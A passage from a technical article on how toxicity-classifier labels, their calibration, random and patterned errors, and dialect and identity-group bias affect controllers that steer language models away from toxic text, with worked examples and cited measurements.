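| Hard, threshold 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Hard, threshold 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Soft labels give the two tokens nearly equal values, although B often leads to text that the classifier labels toxic with high confidence and A never does. A developer who mainly wants to prevent clear abuse would probably prefer the hard label with a threshold of 0.5. Soft labels preserve more information, but an average of scores may not reflect what the developer wants.

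Miscalibration affects both soft and hard labels. Suppose all continuations of one token score 0.7 and all continuations of another score 0.1, but people would call only 20% of the first group and 1% of the second toxic. The correct values of R are 0.80 and 0.99, so the ideal rule cuts the first token's weight relative to the second by about a fifth. Soft labels based on the raw scores give 0.30 and 0.90, which cut that relative weight by two thirds. Hard labels with a threshold of 0.5 are worse, because they give the first token an R of zero and rule it out. However, the developer can fix hard labels by moving one threshold, while soft labels need a correction over the whole range of scores.

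Both kinds of label can change when the classifier does. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers or a log of changes. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Developers should therefore label a whole collection at once and store the raw scores, so they can try other thresholds later.

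Nobody will be able to rescore old texts with Perspective API after it closes, but Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer could run a replacement classifier on some of those texts to find the threshold that best matches an old Perspective threshold.

### What the classifier should read

Labels also depend on which part of the text the developer submits to the classifier. Cutting a continuation after a fixed number of tokens can split its last word, so "assistant" might become "ass". Welbl and colleagues point out this problem in the usual 20-token test and remove incomplete sentences from the end of longer samples. The same trimming makes sense for training texts.

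Long continuations could also be mislabeled, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input. Hartmann and colleagues note that its published documentation didn't mention this limit. At roughly four characters per token, a 20-token continuation fits easily, but a 200-token continuation has about 800 characters, so an insult near the end wouldn't affect its label. A developer can avoid this by scoring the text in pieces and keeping the highest score.

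The developer also has to decide whether to include the prompt in the text the classifier scores. If the prompt is an insult, the classifier may score every continuation as toxic, so the labels don't help the controller choose between tokens. Weng and colleagues scored the generated continuations for TRACE. Without the prompt, however, a reply such as "I completely agree" looks harmless even if it follows a hateful remark.

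### How one label trains every prefix

The classifier scores only whole texts, so Meng and colleagues train NADO by giving every prefix the label of the finished text.

Suppose ten sampled texts start with "He told her she was". Six continue with "a", and three of those become toxic. The other four continue with "so", and none become toxic. If non-toxic texts are labeled 1 and toxic texts 0, the labels average 0.7 for the shared prefix, 0.5 after "a" and 1 after "so". These averages give the controller the estimates of R it needs without anyone having to mark the word where a text became toxic.

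Cross-entropy training moves the network's estimates towards these averages. For an estimate r and a label C, the loss is

−C log r − (1 − C) log(1 − r).

Over all the continuations that the base model might write, C has an average of R, so the expected loss is

−R log r − (1 − R) log(1 − r).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives R / r = (1 − R) / (1 − r), so r = R. For the prefix with an average of 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at r = 0.7, compared with 0.69 at r = 0.5 and 0.76 at r = 0.9. Even a perfect controller has a loss well above zero here, because the same prefix can lead to either label. With soft labels the calculation is the same, except that the best estimate is the average score.

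The squared loss, (r − C)², is also lowest on average when r equals R. But the two losses weigh errors differently, which matters when a network can't fit everything. Estimating 0.02 when R is 0.01 raises the expected cross-entropy about 16 times as much as estimating 0.51 when R is 0.50. The expected squared loss rises by the same amount in both cases.

In theory, this makes cross-entropy better suited to the ideal rule, which depends on ratios of R. The squared loss is a natural match for RAD's rule, which uses differences between scores. Troshin and colleagues tested both losses on the same human ratings with RAD-Q, the faster version of RAD. On 1,000 prompts, with GPT-2 Large as the base model, the squared loss gave a slightly better trade-off between toxicity and fluency.

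### What RAD's loss emphasises

RAD doesn't weight all prefixes equally. If a text has l tokens and a rating y, and the controller's score after t tokens is r(t), Deng and Raffel use the loss

Σ t × (r(t) − y)² / (l(l + 1) / 2),

where the sum runs over all the prefixes. In a 20-token text, the last five prefixes carry 43% of the weight and the first five only 7%.

The weighting favours accuracy on nearly finished texts, where the final label is most reliable. But a controller also has to detect risky openings while there is still time to choose a different one. Deng and Raffel want the score to reflect both the text so far and how it is likely to continue, and the weighting emphasises the text so far.

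If all training texts have the same length, the weighting matters only when the network cannot estimate accurately everywhere. When lengths differ, the weighting also biases the estimates towards shorter texts. For example, if a toxic 20-token comment and a harmless 40-token comment share an opening, their weighted average toxicity is 0.80 instead of 0.50.

### Why TRACE takes the logarithm

TRACE doesn't need labels for prefixes, because its hidden Markov model handles the lookahead. Weng and colleagues fit the token weights to the scores of whole texts. If p is a text's non-toxicity score, the loss is

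(log p − Σ log w(token))²,

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text. Taking logarithms turns the product of the weights into a sum. It also makes errors on toxic texts more costly. Weng and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts 0.5 when the true non-toxicity score is either 0.1 or 0.9:

| Loss for a prediction of 0.5 | True score 0.1 (toxic) | True score 0.9 (non-toxic) |
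|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 2.59 | 0.35 |

With logarithms, the error on the toxic text counts about 7.5 times as much. This partly compensates for the rarity of toxic texts in the training set.

The disadvantage is that the best prediction is no longer the ordinary average. If the classifier can't distinguish two texts that score 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest at their geometric mean, 0.3, instead of 0.5. TRACE's sum over possible continuations is therefore exact for a classifier that tends to overestimate toxicity when its prediction is uncertain. This bias may be useful for avoiding abuse, but the result is not the average Perspective score needed for a soft version of R.

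### A soft label that is almost hard

Before fitting the weights, Weng and colleagues also reshape the scores. For toxicity they use

p′ = sigmoid(10 × logit(p) + 3),

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)) and the sigmoid converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. For p = 0.4, the logit is about −0.405. Multiplying by 10 and adding 3 gives −1.05, and the sigmoid of that is 0.26. The last two columns of the table show the logarithms that the loss would use before and after the transformation.

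| Toxicity score | p | p′ | log p | log p′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | almost 1 | −0.11 | almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.999 | −0.51 | −0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.69 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.26 | −0.92 | −1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.004 | −1.20 | −5.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | −1.61 | −10.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000000006 | −2.30 | −19.0 |

The soft label p′ is 0.5 at p = 0.43, which is a toxicity score of 0.57. It rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between p = 0.37 and p = 0.48, so it is almost a hard label with a threshold at a toxicity score of 0.57. The numbers 10 and 3 determine where that threshold lies and how sharp it is.

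Transforming the scores greatly changes the word weights. Suppose a text scores 0.2 for non-toxicity because of one slur, and all its other words have a weight of 1. Fitting the raw score would give the slur a weight of 0.2, while fitting the transformed score gives it 0.00002. The transformation also improves the weights of ordinary words. If a harmless 20-token text has a raw score of 0.9, its words need an average weight of about 0.995 to match it. In a 200-token text, the same weights multiply to 0.35, so the classifier would label the text probably toxic merely because it is long. Transforming the 0.9 score gives almost exactly 1, which lets ordinary words keep a weight of 1.

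On the logarithmic scale, however, the labels for toxic texts differ widely. Raising the toxicity score from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the logarithm of the label by about 8, more than raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 does. The fit therefore depends heavily on small differences among Perspective's highest scores, even though those differences reflect confidence, not severity. True hard labels wouldn't work with this loss because they would require the logarithm of zero.

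The same formula can also correct calibration. With a multiplier of 1 and a shift of 3, it would adapt scores made for an even mix of toxic and non-toxic texts to a collection in which about 5% are toxic. The multiplier of 10 instead deliberately makes the scores more extreme than the classifier's confidence justifies.

These constants don't carry over to other attributes. To steer texts towards politics, Weng and colleagues fitted a classifier for non-political text with a multiplier of 1 and a shift of −10, which moves the midpoint to p = 0.99995. For toxicity, they found that the transformed targets formed two groups, near 0 and near 1, but the fitted classifier's outputs often stayed in one group. They also used the transformation during generation to strengthen the steering. They don't report TRACE's results without the training-time transformation, so its contribution to the low toxicity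 scores is unknown.

### Other labels that researchers have tried

Developers can discard texts that only a minority of raters call toxic, as Liu and colleagues did for DExperts. This gives an expert and an anti-expert clearer examples to imitate, but it can bias a controller that estimates R. Suppose 60% of a prefix's continuations are clearly harmless, 10% are clearly toxic and 30% are doubtful. Discarding the doubtful ones gives an estimate for R of 60/70, or about 0.86. If the developer wants the controller to avoid doubtful texts too, the correct value is 0.60.

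Labels can also preserve disagreement among raters by recording the fraction who called a text toxic. Deng and Raffel trained RAD on such labels. Troshin and colleagues trained RAD-Q on these fractions for seven attributes at once, including insults, threats and obscenity, but steered with only the toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues trained the classifier for their rejection method on rater fractions. They accepted a continuation only if its toxicity score was below 0.01, a cut-off that would make little sense for Perspective scores. None of these experiments shows how much the fractions helped compared with hard labels for the same texts.

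Distillation trains a controller on the scores of another controller, such as RAD, instead of the label for the whole comment. If raters gave a comment a toxicity of 0.8, ordinary training assigns 0.8 to all its prefixes, including a harmless opening. RAD might score that opening at 0.1 and raise its score only when the insult begins. But a controller trained to imitate RAD also learns RAD's mistakes.

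The table compares Troshin and colleagues' two versions of RAD-Q at roughly similar perplexity, using GPT-2 Large as the base model and 20 candidate tokens per step.

| Labels for RAD-Q | Strength β | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 30 | 0.218 | 0.029 | 12.0 |
| RAD's scores | 50 | 0.212 | 0.043 | 12.0 |
| Human ratings | 100 | 0.143 | 0.004 | 14.8 |
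| RAD's scores | 200 | 0.117 | 0.005 | 15.8 |
| Human ratings | 200 | 0.113 | 0.002 | 25.3 |
| RAD's scores | 300 | 0.097 | 0.002 | 24.5 |

Imitating RAD has a small advantage over using human ratings, and the advantage depends on the metric. Under strong steering, imitating RAD gives a lower expected maximum toxicity for a similar loss of fluency. But it doesn't reduce the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, and under mild steering that share is higher than with human ratings.

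This comparison doesn't isolate the labels either. When Troshin and colleagues trained on human ratings, they gave longer prefixes more weight, as RAD does, but they dropped that weighting for distillation, so the labels or the weighting could explain the differences in the table. Their test of squared loss against cross-entropy kept the labels the same, so it isolates the effect of the loss.

TRACE would be convenient for testing the labels because refitting its weights is fast. A developer could fit them to raw scores, recalibrated scores, transformed scores and hard labels for the same continuations, while keeping the hidden Markov model and the loss fixed. The developer would also need to replace zeros in the hard labels with a small positive value, and that value would affect how strongly TRACE penalises offensive words.

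## How the classifier's mistakes reach the controller, and what limits them

A controller learns to predict the classifier's labels, including the wrong ones. If the mistakes are random, toxic texts that the classifier misses damage the steering much more than harmless texts it flags as toxic. But classifiers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of text, and then the false flags also train the controller to avoid harmless wording.

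### What random errors do to the estimates

Suppose the classifier falsely flags a share f of non-toxic texts and misses a share m of toxic ones, whatever the prefix. After a prefix with success probability R, a share R of the continuations is non-toxic, and 1 − f of those get the label "non-toxic". The remaining 1 − R are toxic, but a share m of them gets the same label. The controller therefore learns

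(1 − f)R + m(1 − R)

in place of R.

In the two-token example, R is 0.5 after token A and 0.9 after token B. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the controller learns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55 for A and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83 for B. The table also shows what the controller learns when the classifier makes only one kind of error.

| Labels | Learned value, A | Learned value, B | Steered probability, A | Steered probability, B |
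|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| False flags only | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Misses only | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

False flags alone don't change the controller's output, because they multiply every estimate by 1 − f, where f is the false-flag rate, and a common factor cancels in the softmax. Misses raise low estimates more than high ones, so the controller suppresses the most dangerous tokens too little. For example, a token that always leads to toxic text should have an R of zero and never appear. With a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-flag rate, the controller instead learns 0.2 for that token and 0.9 for a perfectly safe one, so the dangerous token keeps 22% of its original weight relative to the safe one.

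Stronger steering only partly corrects this. Raising the learned values to the power 1.43 restores the correct balance between A and B, but the token that always leads to toxic text keeps about 12% of its relative weight.

For whole texts, a perfect controller trained on these labels gives the same result as rejecting texts with the same classifier until one passes. The share of toxic texts falls from 34% to about 10%. Every text the classifier passes becomes about 1.5 times as likely, including the toxic texts it misses. Steering can therefore make some forms of abuse more common while reducing toxicity overall. The effect is large here because the classifier rejects a third of all texts. When it rejects only 5%, the missed texts become about 5% more likely.

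Collecting more samples doesn't remove the classifier's error. With 100 continuations of token A, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the gap between 0.55 and the true 0.5. With 10,000 continuations, the standard error shrinks to 0.005, but the estimate settles on 0.55.

### Most flags can be wrong when toxicity is rare

Suppose 1% of continuations are toxic, and the classifier misses 10% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic ones. Among 10,000 continuations, it flags 90 of the 100 toxic ones and 495 of the 9,900 non-toxic ones, so only about 15% of the flagged texts are toxic.

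| Toxic share of 10,000 texts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 4% | 360 | 480 | 43% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 300 | 92% |

Riskier prompts therefore improve the labels as well as supplying more toxic examples. Raising the classifier's threshold also reduces false flags, but it usually increases misses. If 1% of texts are toxic and the classifier still misses 10% of those, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. Welbl and colleagues saw the same problem in heavily detoxified models, where human raters disagreed with most of the remaining very high toxicity scores.

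A controller that estimates R can tolerate many random false flags. In the 1% example, a perfect controller would still cut the toxic share to about 0.1%. These labels would work less well for a method that trains an anti-expert on flagged texts, as DExperts does with human ratings, because 85% of the anti-expert's training texts would be harmless.

### When the errors follow a pattern

The cancellation depends on false flags being equally common after every token. Suppose two tokens are equally safe, with an R of 0.99, but one often leads to swearing used for emphasis. The classifier falsely flags 50% of harmless texts after that token and 5% after the other, and it misses 10% of toxic texts after either one. The learned values are then about 0.50 and 0.94, so the controller cuts the first token's relative weight almost in half with no gain in safety.

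If the classifier misses some kinds of toxic text more often than others, its errors can even reverse the steering. Suppose half of one token's continuations are toxic, but subtle enough that the classifier misses 80% of them. Only 10% of another token's continuations are toxic, and the classifier misses 10% of those. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic continuations of each token, the controller learns a 0.875 probability of non-toxic text for the first token and 0.865 for the second. It therefore slightly favors the first token, which is five times as likely to lead to toxic text.

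There is good evidence that single words strongly influence toxicity scores. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced one word at a time with a placeholder in 1,000 machine-written texts and measured how the scores changed. The most influential words for Perspective API included "inferior", "burden", "bother" and "weak", none of which is abusive by itself, and names of identity groups, which are discussed in the next section.

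Shen and colleagues also took 120 hateful texts that three detectors had all caught, and used a program to replace important words with near-synonyms until a detector's classification changed. Changing about 12% of the words was enough to evade Perspective API on 97% of the texts. The altered texts had a perplexity above 100, so many probably read awkwardly, and a steered language model doesn't search for substitutions that evade a detector. But the result shows that a detector can flag an insult in one wording and miss it in another, and a controller trained on its labels would learn to penalise only the first wording.

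Meng and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their translation experiment. Their formality classifier may have relied on "superficial or even spurious features", such as "hmm", "uh" and "gonna", and NADO tended to fix those words. Some of the gain in formality may therefore come from these word changes rather than from making the whole sentence more formal. A toxicity controller could similarly remove a swear word from a threat but leave the threat in place.

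Classifiers' misses follow patterns, most clearly with implicit abuse, which relies on sarcasm, insinuation or background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues cite work showing that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech and detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. It also wrongly flags counterspeech, which answers hateful remarks and often repeats their vocabulary. Part of the difficulty comes from the human labels, since Dan and colleagues note that implicit toxicity is harder for people to annotate too. A controller with one weight per token, such as TRACE, would miss some implicit abuse even if the labels were perfect.

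There is little evidence on how much implicit abuse gets past a controller. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the DExperts experiments and found no toxic output on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but 1.5% on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The gap is small and depends on a scorer with a threshold of 0.5, so any insinuation the scorer missed counted as safe.

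Words cut off at the end of a text, such as "assistant" shortened to "ass", cause more systematic false flags unless the developer trims them. A false flag affects the whole continuation, but it does the most damage at the final token, where the harmless beginning of a word appears to be the cause of the toxic label. RAD's training would make this worse because it gives later prefixes more weight.

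### Measured error rates on machine-written text

Welbl and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on forum comments are outside their intended domain when they score a language model's output. The best recent measurements concern hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. Shen and colleagues labelled 7,838 texts by six language models, 3,641 of them as hateful. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) later had GPT-5-mini label the same texts. The rates for the other three detectors can be calculated from their precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hateful texts caught).

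| Labeller | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 22% | 13% |
| OpenAI's Moderation | 19% | 10% |
| TweetHate, an open classifier | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18% | 8% |

These rates are probably worse than they would be on everyday text. All the prompts asked about identity groups, and many included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. The resulting non-hateful texts contain a lot of swearing and strong opinions, which make them hard for detectors to classify.

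The domain mismatch doesn't always make detectors worse. Perspective API's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 on human-written posts and above 0.80 on texts from four of the six models, but only 0.62 on GPT-4's texts. It falsely flagged 54% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts, compared with about 19% of GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to swearing, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. They also found GPT-4's wording more varied and less natural.

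GPT-5-mini's errors also depended on which model wrote the text. Its labels differed from the human ones for 29% of the texts by OPT, an older model from Meta, but for about 6% of those by GPT-3.5. Some of these differences may reflect real ambiguity rather than error, since the human labellers also agreed with each other much less often about OPT's texts, which can be incoherent.

A developer therefore can't look up an error rate for a classifier and apply it to a different base model. The rate is also getting harder to measure as models become safer. When Becker and colleagues tried the same kinds of prompts on GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two newer OpenAI models, neither wrote any hateful text, so there was nothing from which to estimate the miss rate.

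### Checking labels by hand

The most direct remedy is to have people check some of the labels, starting with the flagged texts. In the example with 1% toxicity, checking all 585 flagged texts would take about 6% of the work of labelling the whole collection. It would remove all the false flags, whether or not they follow a pattern, but it would not catch the 10 toxic texts the classifier missed.

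Finding those misses takes much more work because they are hidden among about 9,400 unflagged texts. If people checked 500 of these at random and found nothing toxic, up to 0.6% of the unflagged texts could still plausibly be toxic. That would mean about 56 missed texts against 90 caught, or a miss rate of 38%, so a random check of this size can't distinguish a good classifier from a poor one.

Checking only the labels that are likely to be wrong is more efficient. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled software developers' conversations, and a second program, the validator, flagged labels that were probably wrong so that people could check them. Of 200 conversations the language model called toxic, 7 were not. An estimated 0.105% of the conversations the validator did not flag had a wrong label.

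That is an impressive result, but a low error rate can still mean missing a large share of toxic conversations when they are rare. If 1% of conversations were toxic and all the remaining errors were misses, an error rate of 0.1% would mean missing a tenth of the toxic ones. The study also used human-written conversations, and a validator might not detect the errors a classifier typically makes on a particular base model's output.

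Human checkers also make mistakes. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) compared three people's toxicity labels for 1,000 responses with labels settled by experts. Each person missed 14% to 21% of the toxic responses and wrongly flagged 7% to 20% of the non-toxic ones. Having several people check each text and discuss the difficult ones should reduce these errors, but it costs more.

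### Correcting for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, a developer can undo their effect on the average. Solving the formula for R gives

R = (learned value − m) / (1 − f − m).

The correction gives (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.5 for token A and (0.83 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.9 for token B, which are the true values. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, the Rogan-Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

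Steering needs even less information, because the denominator cancels in the softmax and the controller only has to subtract the miss rate, m, from each learned value. But m is the harder of the two rates to measure, and a small error in it matters most for dangerous tokens. If the true R is 0.02, the controller learns 0.214. Subtracting the correct 0.2 leaves 0.014, but subtracting 0.15 leaves 0.064, more than four times as much. If the estimate of m is too high, the result can be negative.

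A developer can also build the correction into the training by replacing every label C with (C − m) / (1 − f − m), which averages out to R. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a non-toxic label becomes 1.14 and a toxic one becomes −0.29. The corrected labels work directly with the squared loss, but their wider spread adds noise, so the controller needs more samples. None of the controllers described in earlier sections includes such a correction.

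Corrections of this kind are more common in measurement. For example, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops statistical tests that allow for an imperfect judge and tries them on toxicity classifiers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to compare toxicity in Reddit communities devoted to arguments about AI with that in general AI communities. On 766 posts with human labels, the model falsely flagged 32 of 654 non-toxic posts (4.9%) and missed 24 of 112 toxic ones (21%).

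Applying these overall rates to the general communities would give a negative share of toxic posts, because GPT-5.4-mini flagged only 4.4% of all their posts, less than the overall false-flag rate. The published figures imply a false-flag rate of about 9% in the argumentative communities and 2% in the general ones. Heated but acceptable posts are easier to mistake for toxic ones.

Correcting with separate error rates for the two groups raised the odds ratio, which measures how much more common toxicity is in one group than the other, from 9.2 to 11.1. The human labels alone gave 20.4. But the human-labelled sample from the general communities contained only about seven toxic posts, so neither the corrected ratio nor the human-label ratio is precise. Estimating error rates is even harder for a controller, because they can change with every prefix and no one can check enough texts to measure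 them all.

### Combining several classifiers

Several classifiers can correct each other's mistakes if they make different ones. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all now old models, on the 1,000 responses mentioned above, and the three often made the same mistakes. All three missed the same 14.2% of toxic responses and flagged the same 4.3% of non-toxic ones. If their errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 4.5% and 0.3%.

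The table shows the error rates for different ways of combining the three labels. The last column shows how much weight a token that always leads to toxic text would keep relative to a perfectly safe one, calculated with the formula for random errors.

| Rule for calling a response toxic | False flags | Misses | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 flags it | 13% | 20% | 24% |
| At least one model flags it | 27% | 14% | 19% |
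| At least two models flag it | 11% | 32% | 36% |
| All three models flag it | 4% | 74% | 77% |

A majority vote was worse for steering than GPT-4 alone, because Claude-2 missed about two thirds of the toxic responses and GPT-4 Turbo missed a third. Labeling a response toxic if any model flags it gives the best figure in the last column, but only if we assume that false flags are random. In practice, each model's false flags follow patterns, so the controller would learn to avoid every kind of harmless text that any of the three tends to flag.

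Classifiers with similar training are especially likely to share errors. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective API, was trained on comments that Jigsaw had released, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Using it alongside Perspective API would therefore probably do little to keep harmless swearing from being scored as toxic.

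Disagreement between classifiers may be more useful for deciding which texts people should check. But the three models disagreed on 47% of the responses, so people would have to check almost half of them and would still miss the errors that all three models share. It might be better to use one strong general classifier and another trained on implicit abuse, and have people check the texts where the two disagree.

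### Language models as labellers

A language model can label texts according to a written definition, so a developer can tell it to accept swearing without an insult or to count sarcasm aimed at a person as toxic. It can also read the prompt along with the continuation. These abilities make it a natural replacement for Perspective API, but the labels depend heavily on the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues gave eight language models the same definition and rules for the same 766 Reddit posts. The table gives approximate error rates for four of the models.

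| Language model | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10% | 11% |
| GLM-4-32B | 2% | 62% |

Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-5.4-mini because it agreed best with the human labels overall. This made sense for measuring how common toxicity is, since false flags and misses partly cancel in the total. A developer training a controller might prefer the older GPT-5-mini, which missed almost no toxic text, and have people check what it flags.

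Language models' errors also follow patterns. Of the 24 toxic posts that GPT-5.4-mini missed, 10 used sarcasm or mild derision and 9 expressed contempt for AI-generated content. Of the 32 posts it wrongly flagged, 13 criticised AI products or companies in strong language, 9 only disagreed with the other side, and 3 were by people reporting harassment they had experienced. Older classifiers have the same weaknesses. However, the human annotators also disagreed about some posts near the line between harsh criticism and abuse.

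The advantage over conventional classifiers on machine-written text is modest so far. In the HateBench comparison, GPT-5-mini missed 8% of the hateful texts and Perspective API missed 13%, but GPT-5-mini falsely flagged almost as many harmless ones. Stronger models are now available and may well do better, though the results for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini show that a newer model doesn't necessarily miss less.

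Scores from language models need extra care when used as soft labels, because Dan and colleagues report that these models are often poorly calibrated as toxicity detectors. Yes-or-no labels, or scores recalibrated on human judgements, are safer. The developer should also record the exact model version and prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind OpenAI's moderation service can change while its name stays the same, and that developers usually track their prompt versions no better.

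### Do methods without a trained controller escape the problem?

Some steering methods require no training, but most of them still need a way to tell toxic text from non-toxic text. TIDE, which Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) introduce in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, is one example. It changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the base model.

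TIDE lets the base model continue the prompt and sends the continuation to a toxicity scorer. If the score is 0.5 or higher, it adds small random changes to the embeddings, then generates and scores a continuation for each variant. It uses these scores to estimate which direction will reduce toxicity and moves the embeddings that way. The cycle usually repeats fewer than four times and ends as soon as a score falls below 0.5.

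The scorer's errors therefore affect the output directly. If the scorer misses an insult, TIDE stops and returns it. If the scorer flags a harmless continuation, TIDE alters the prompt unnecessarily. A trained controller averages over many labels, while TIDE acts on a handful of scores for one prompt. But a developer who finds a better scorer can switch to it without labelling a new collection or training anything. Saglam and Kalogerias measured TIDE's results with Perspective API, so their evaluation can't reveal abuse that Perspective API misses.

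Rejection depends on a classifier in the same way. Methods trained on human-rated comments, such as DExperts and RAD, don't need an automatic labeller, but they inherit the raters' errors.

Self-debiasing, which Saglam and Kalogerias list among the methods without a learned component, comes closest to avoiding a classifier's mistakes. It gives the base model a written description of toxic text and lowers the probability of words that this description makes more likely. It uses no external scorer during generation. But it depends on the base model's ability to recognise toxicity, which also has blind spots. That ability may also weaken when developers filter toxic text out of the training data. Welbl and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier built on their model's internal representations became less accurate after heavy filtering, as its F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

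## What happens to dialects and mentions of minority groups

Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text more often when it contains features of African-American English or mentions a minority group. A controller trained on those labels makes the model produce less of this text, even when it is no more toxic than other text, and stronger steering increases this effect. Two studies from 2021 measured this kind of harm in detoxified models, but neither tested a controller trained on the base model's own continuations.

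### Where the bias in the labels comes from

Some of the bias comes from raters who misread a dialect. Some everyday words in African-American English sound like insults to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95, compared with 0.06 for "I saw him yesterday", though speakers of the dialect understand the first sentence as harmless.

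Sap and colleagues then examined two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and compared African-American English with White-aligned English, their term for the English typical of white Americans on Twitter. A classifier trained on the smaller set, about 25,000 tweets, wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% in White-aligned English. It also wrongly labelled 7.9% of the hateful or offensive tweets in White-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% in African-American English. A classifier trained on the larger set, about 100,000 tweets, wrongly labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African-American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in White-aligned English.

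These figures may understate the bias because they count errors against the raters' own labels. If the raters wrongly called a tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the classifier's label counts as correct. But the words that identify the dialect include "ass", so part of the gap could reflect swearing in general. Sap and colleagues therefore also looked at tweets by people who had reported their race. The first classifier labelled tweets by African Americans offensive about 1.5 times as often as those by white users. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

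Correctly labelled training texts can also produce bias if they mention a group mostly in abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 10% of the comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. The classifiers saw too few harmless uses of the word to learn that it is not a sign of abuse.

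Better instructions for raters could reduce the first kind of bias but not the second, which calls for more harmless examples. For Perspective API, nobody outside Jigsaw can tell how much each contributes because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or which texts they saw.

### Current classifiers and other languages

*How AI Fails* (2025) found the same pattern in a more recent test of a toxicity model. At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of harmless posts in African-American English than in standard American English, so moving the threshold doesn't remove the difference. Most scores were low in both groups, with a median of about 0.05 for African-American English and almost zero for standard American English. Such a small difference would hardly affect a controller trained on soft labels, so most of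 the damage would come from the minority of dialect texts with high scores.

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) compared four commercial moderation services, including Perspective API and OpenAI's. The gaps between groups were largest for comments about sexual orientation, and OpenAI's service had the largest gaps overall. One of their two measures compares only how often a service flags comments about each group, so it may partly reflect real differences in how many of those comments are toxic.

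Language models used as moderators also have trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts labelled by members of the communities concerned. None reliably matched those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were already old, so stronger models may do better. The comparison is also rough, because for two of the moderation systems the study counted any flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory.

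Reclaimed slurs are a special case for steering. Welbl and colleagues argue that because a language model has no identity, it can't safely write these slurs even if members of the group can, though they accept that some applications need an exception. Their argument doesn't justify suppressing a dialect's grammar or the word "Muslim", and a controller that suppresses these makes the model less useful to many people.

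A classifier can be too strict or too lenient in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues cite work showing that Perspective API rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. The API also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

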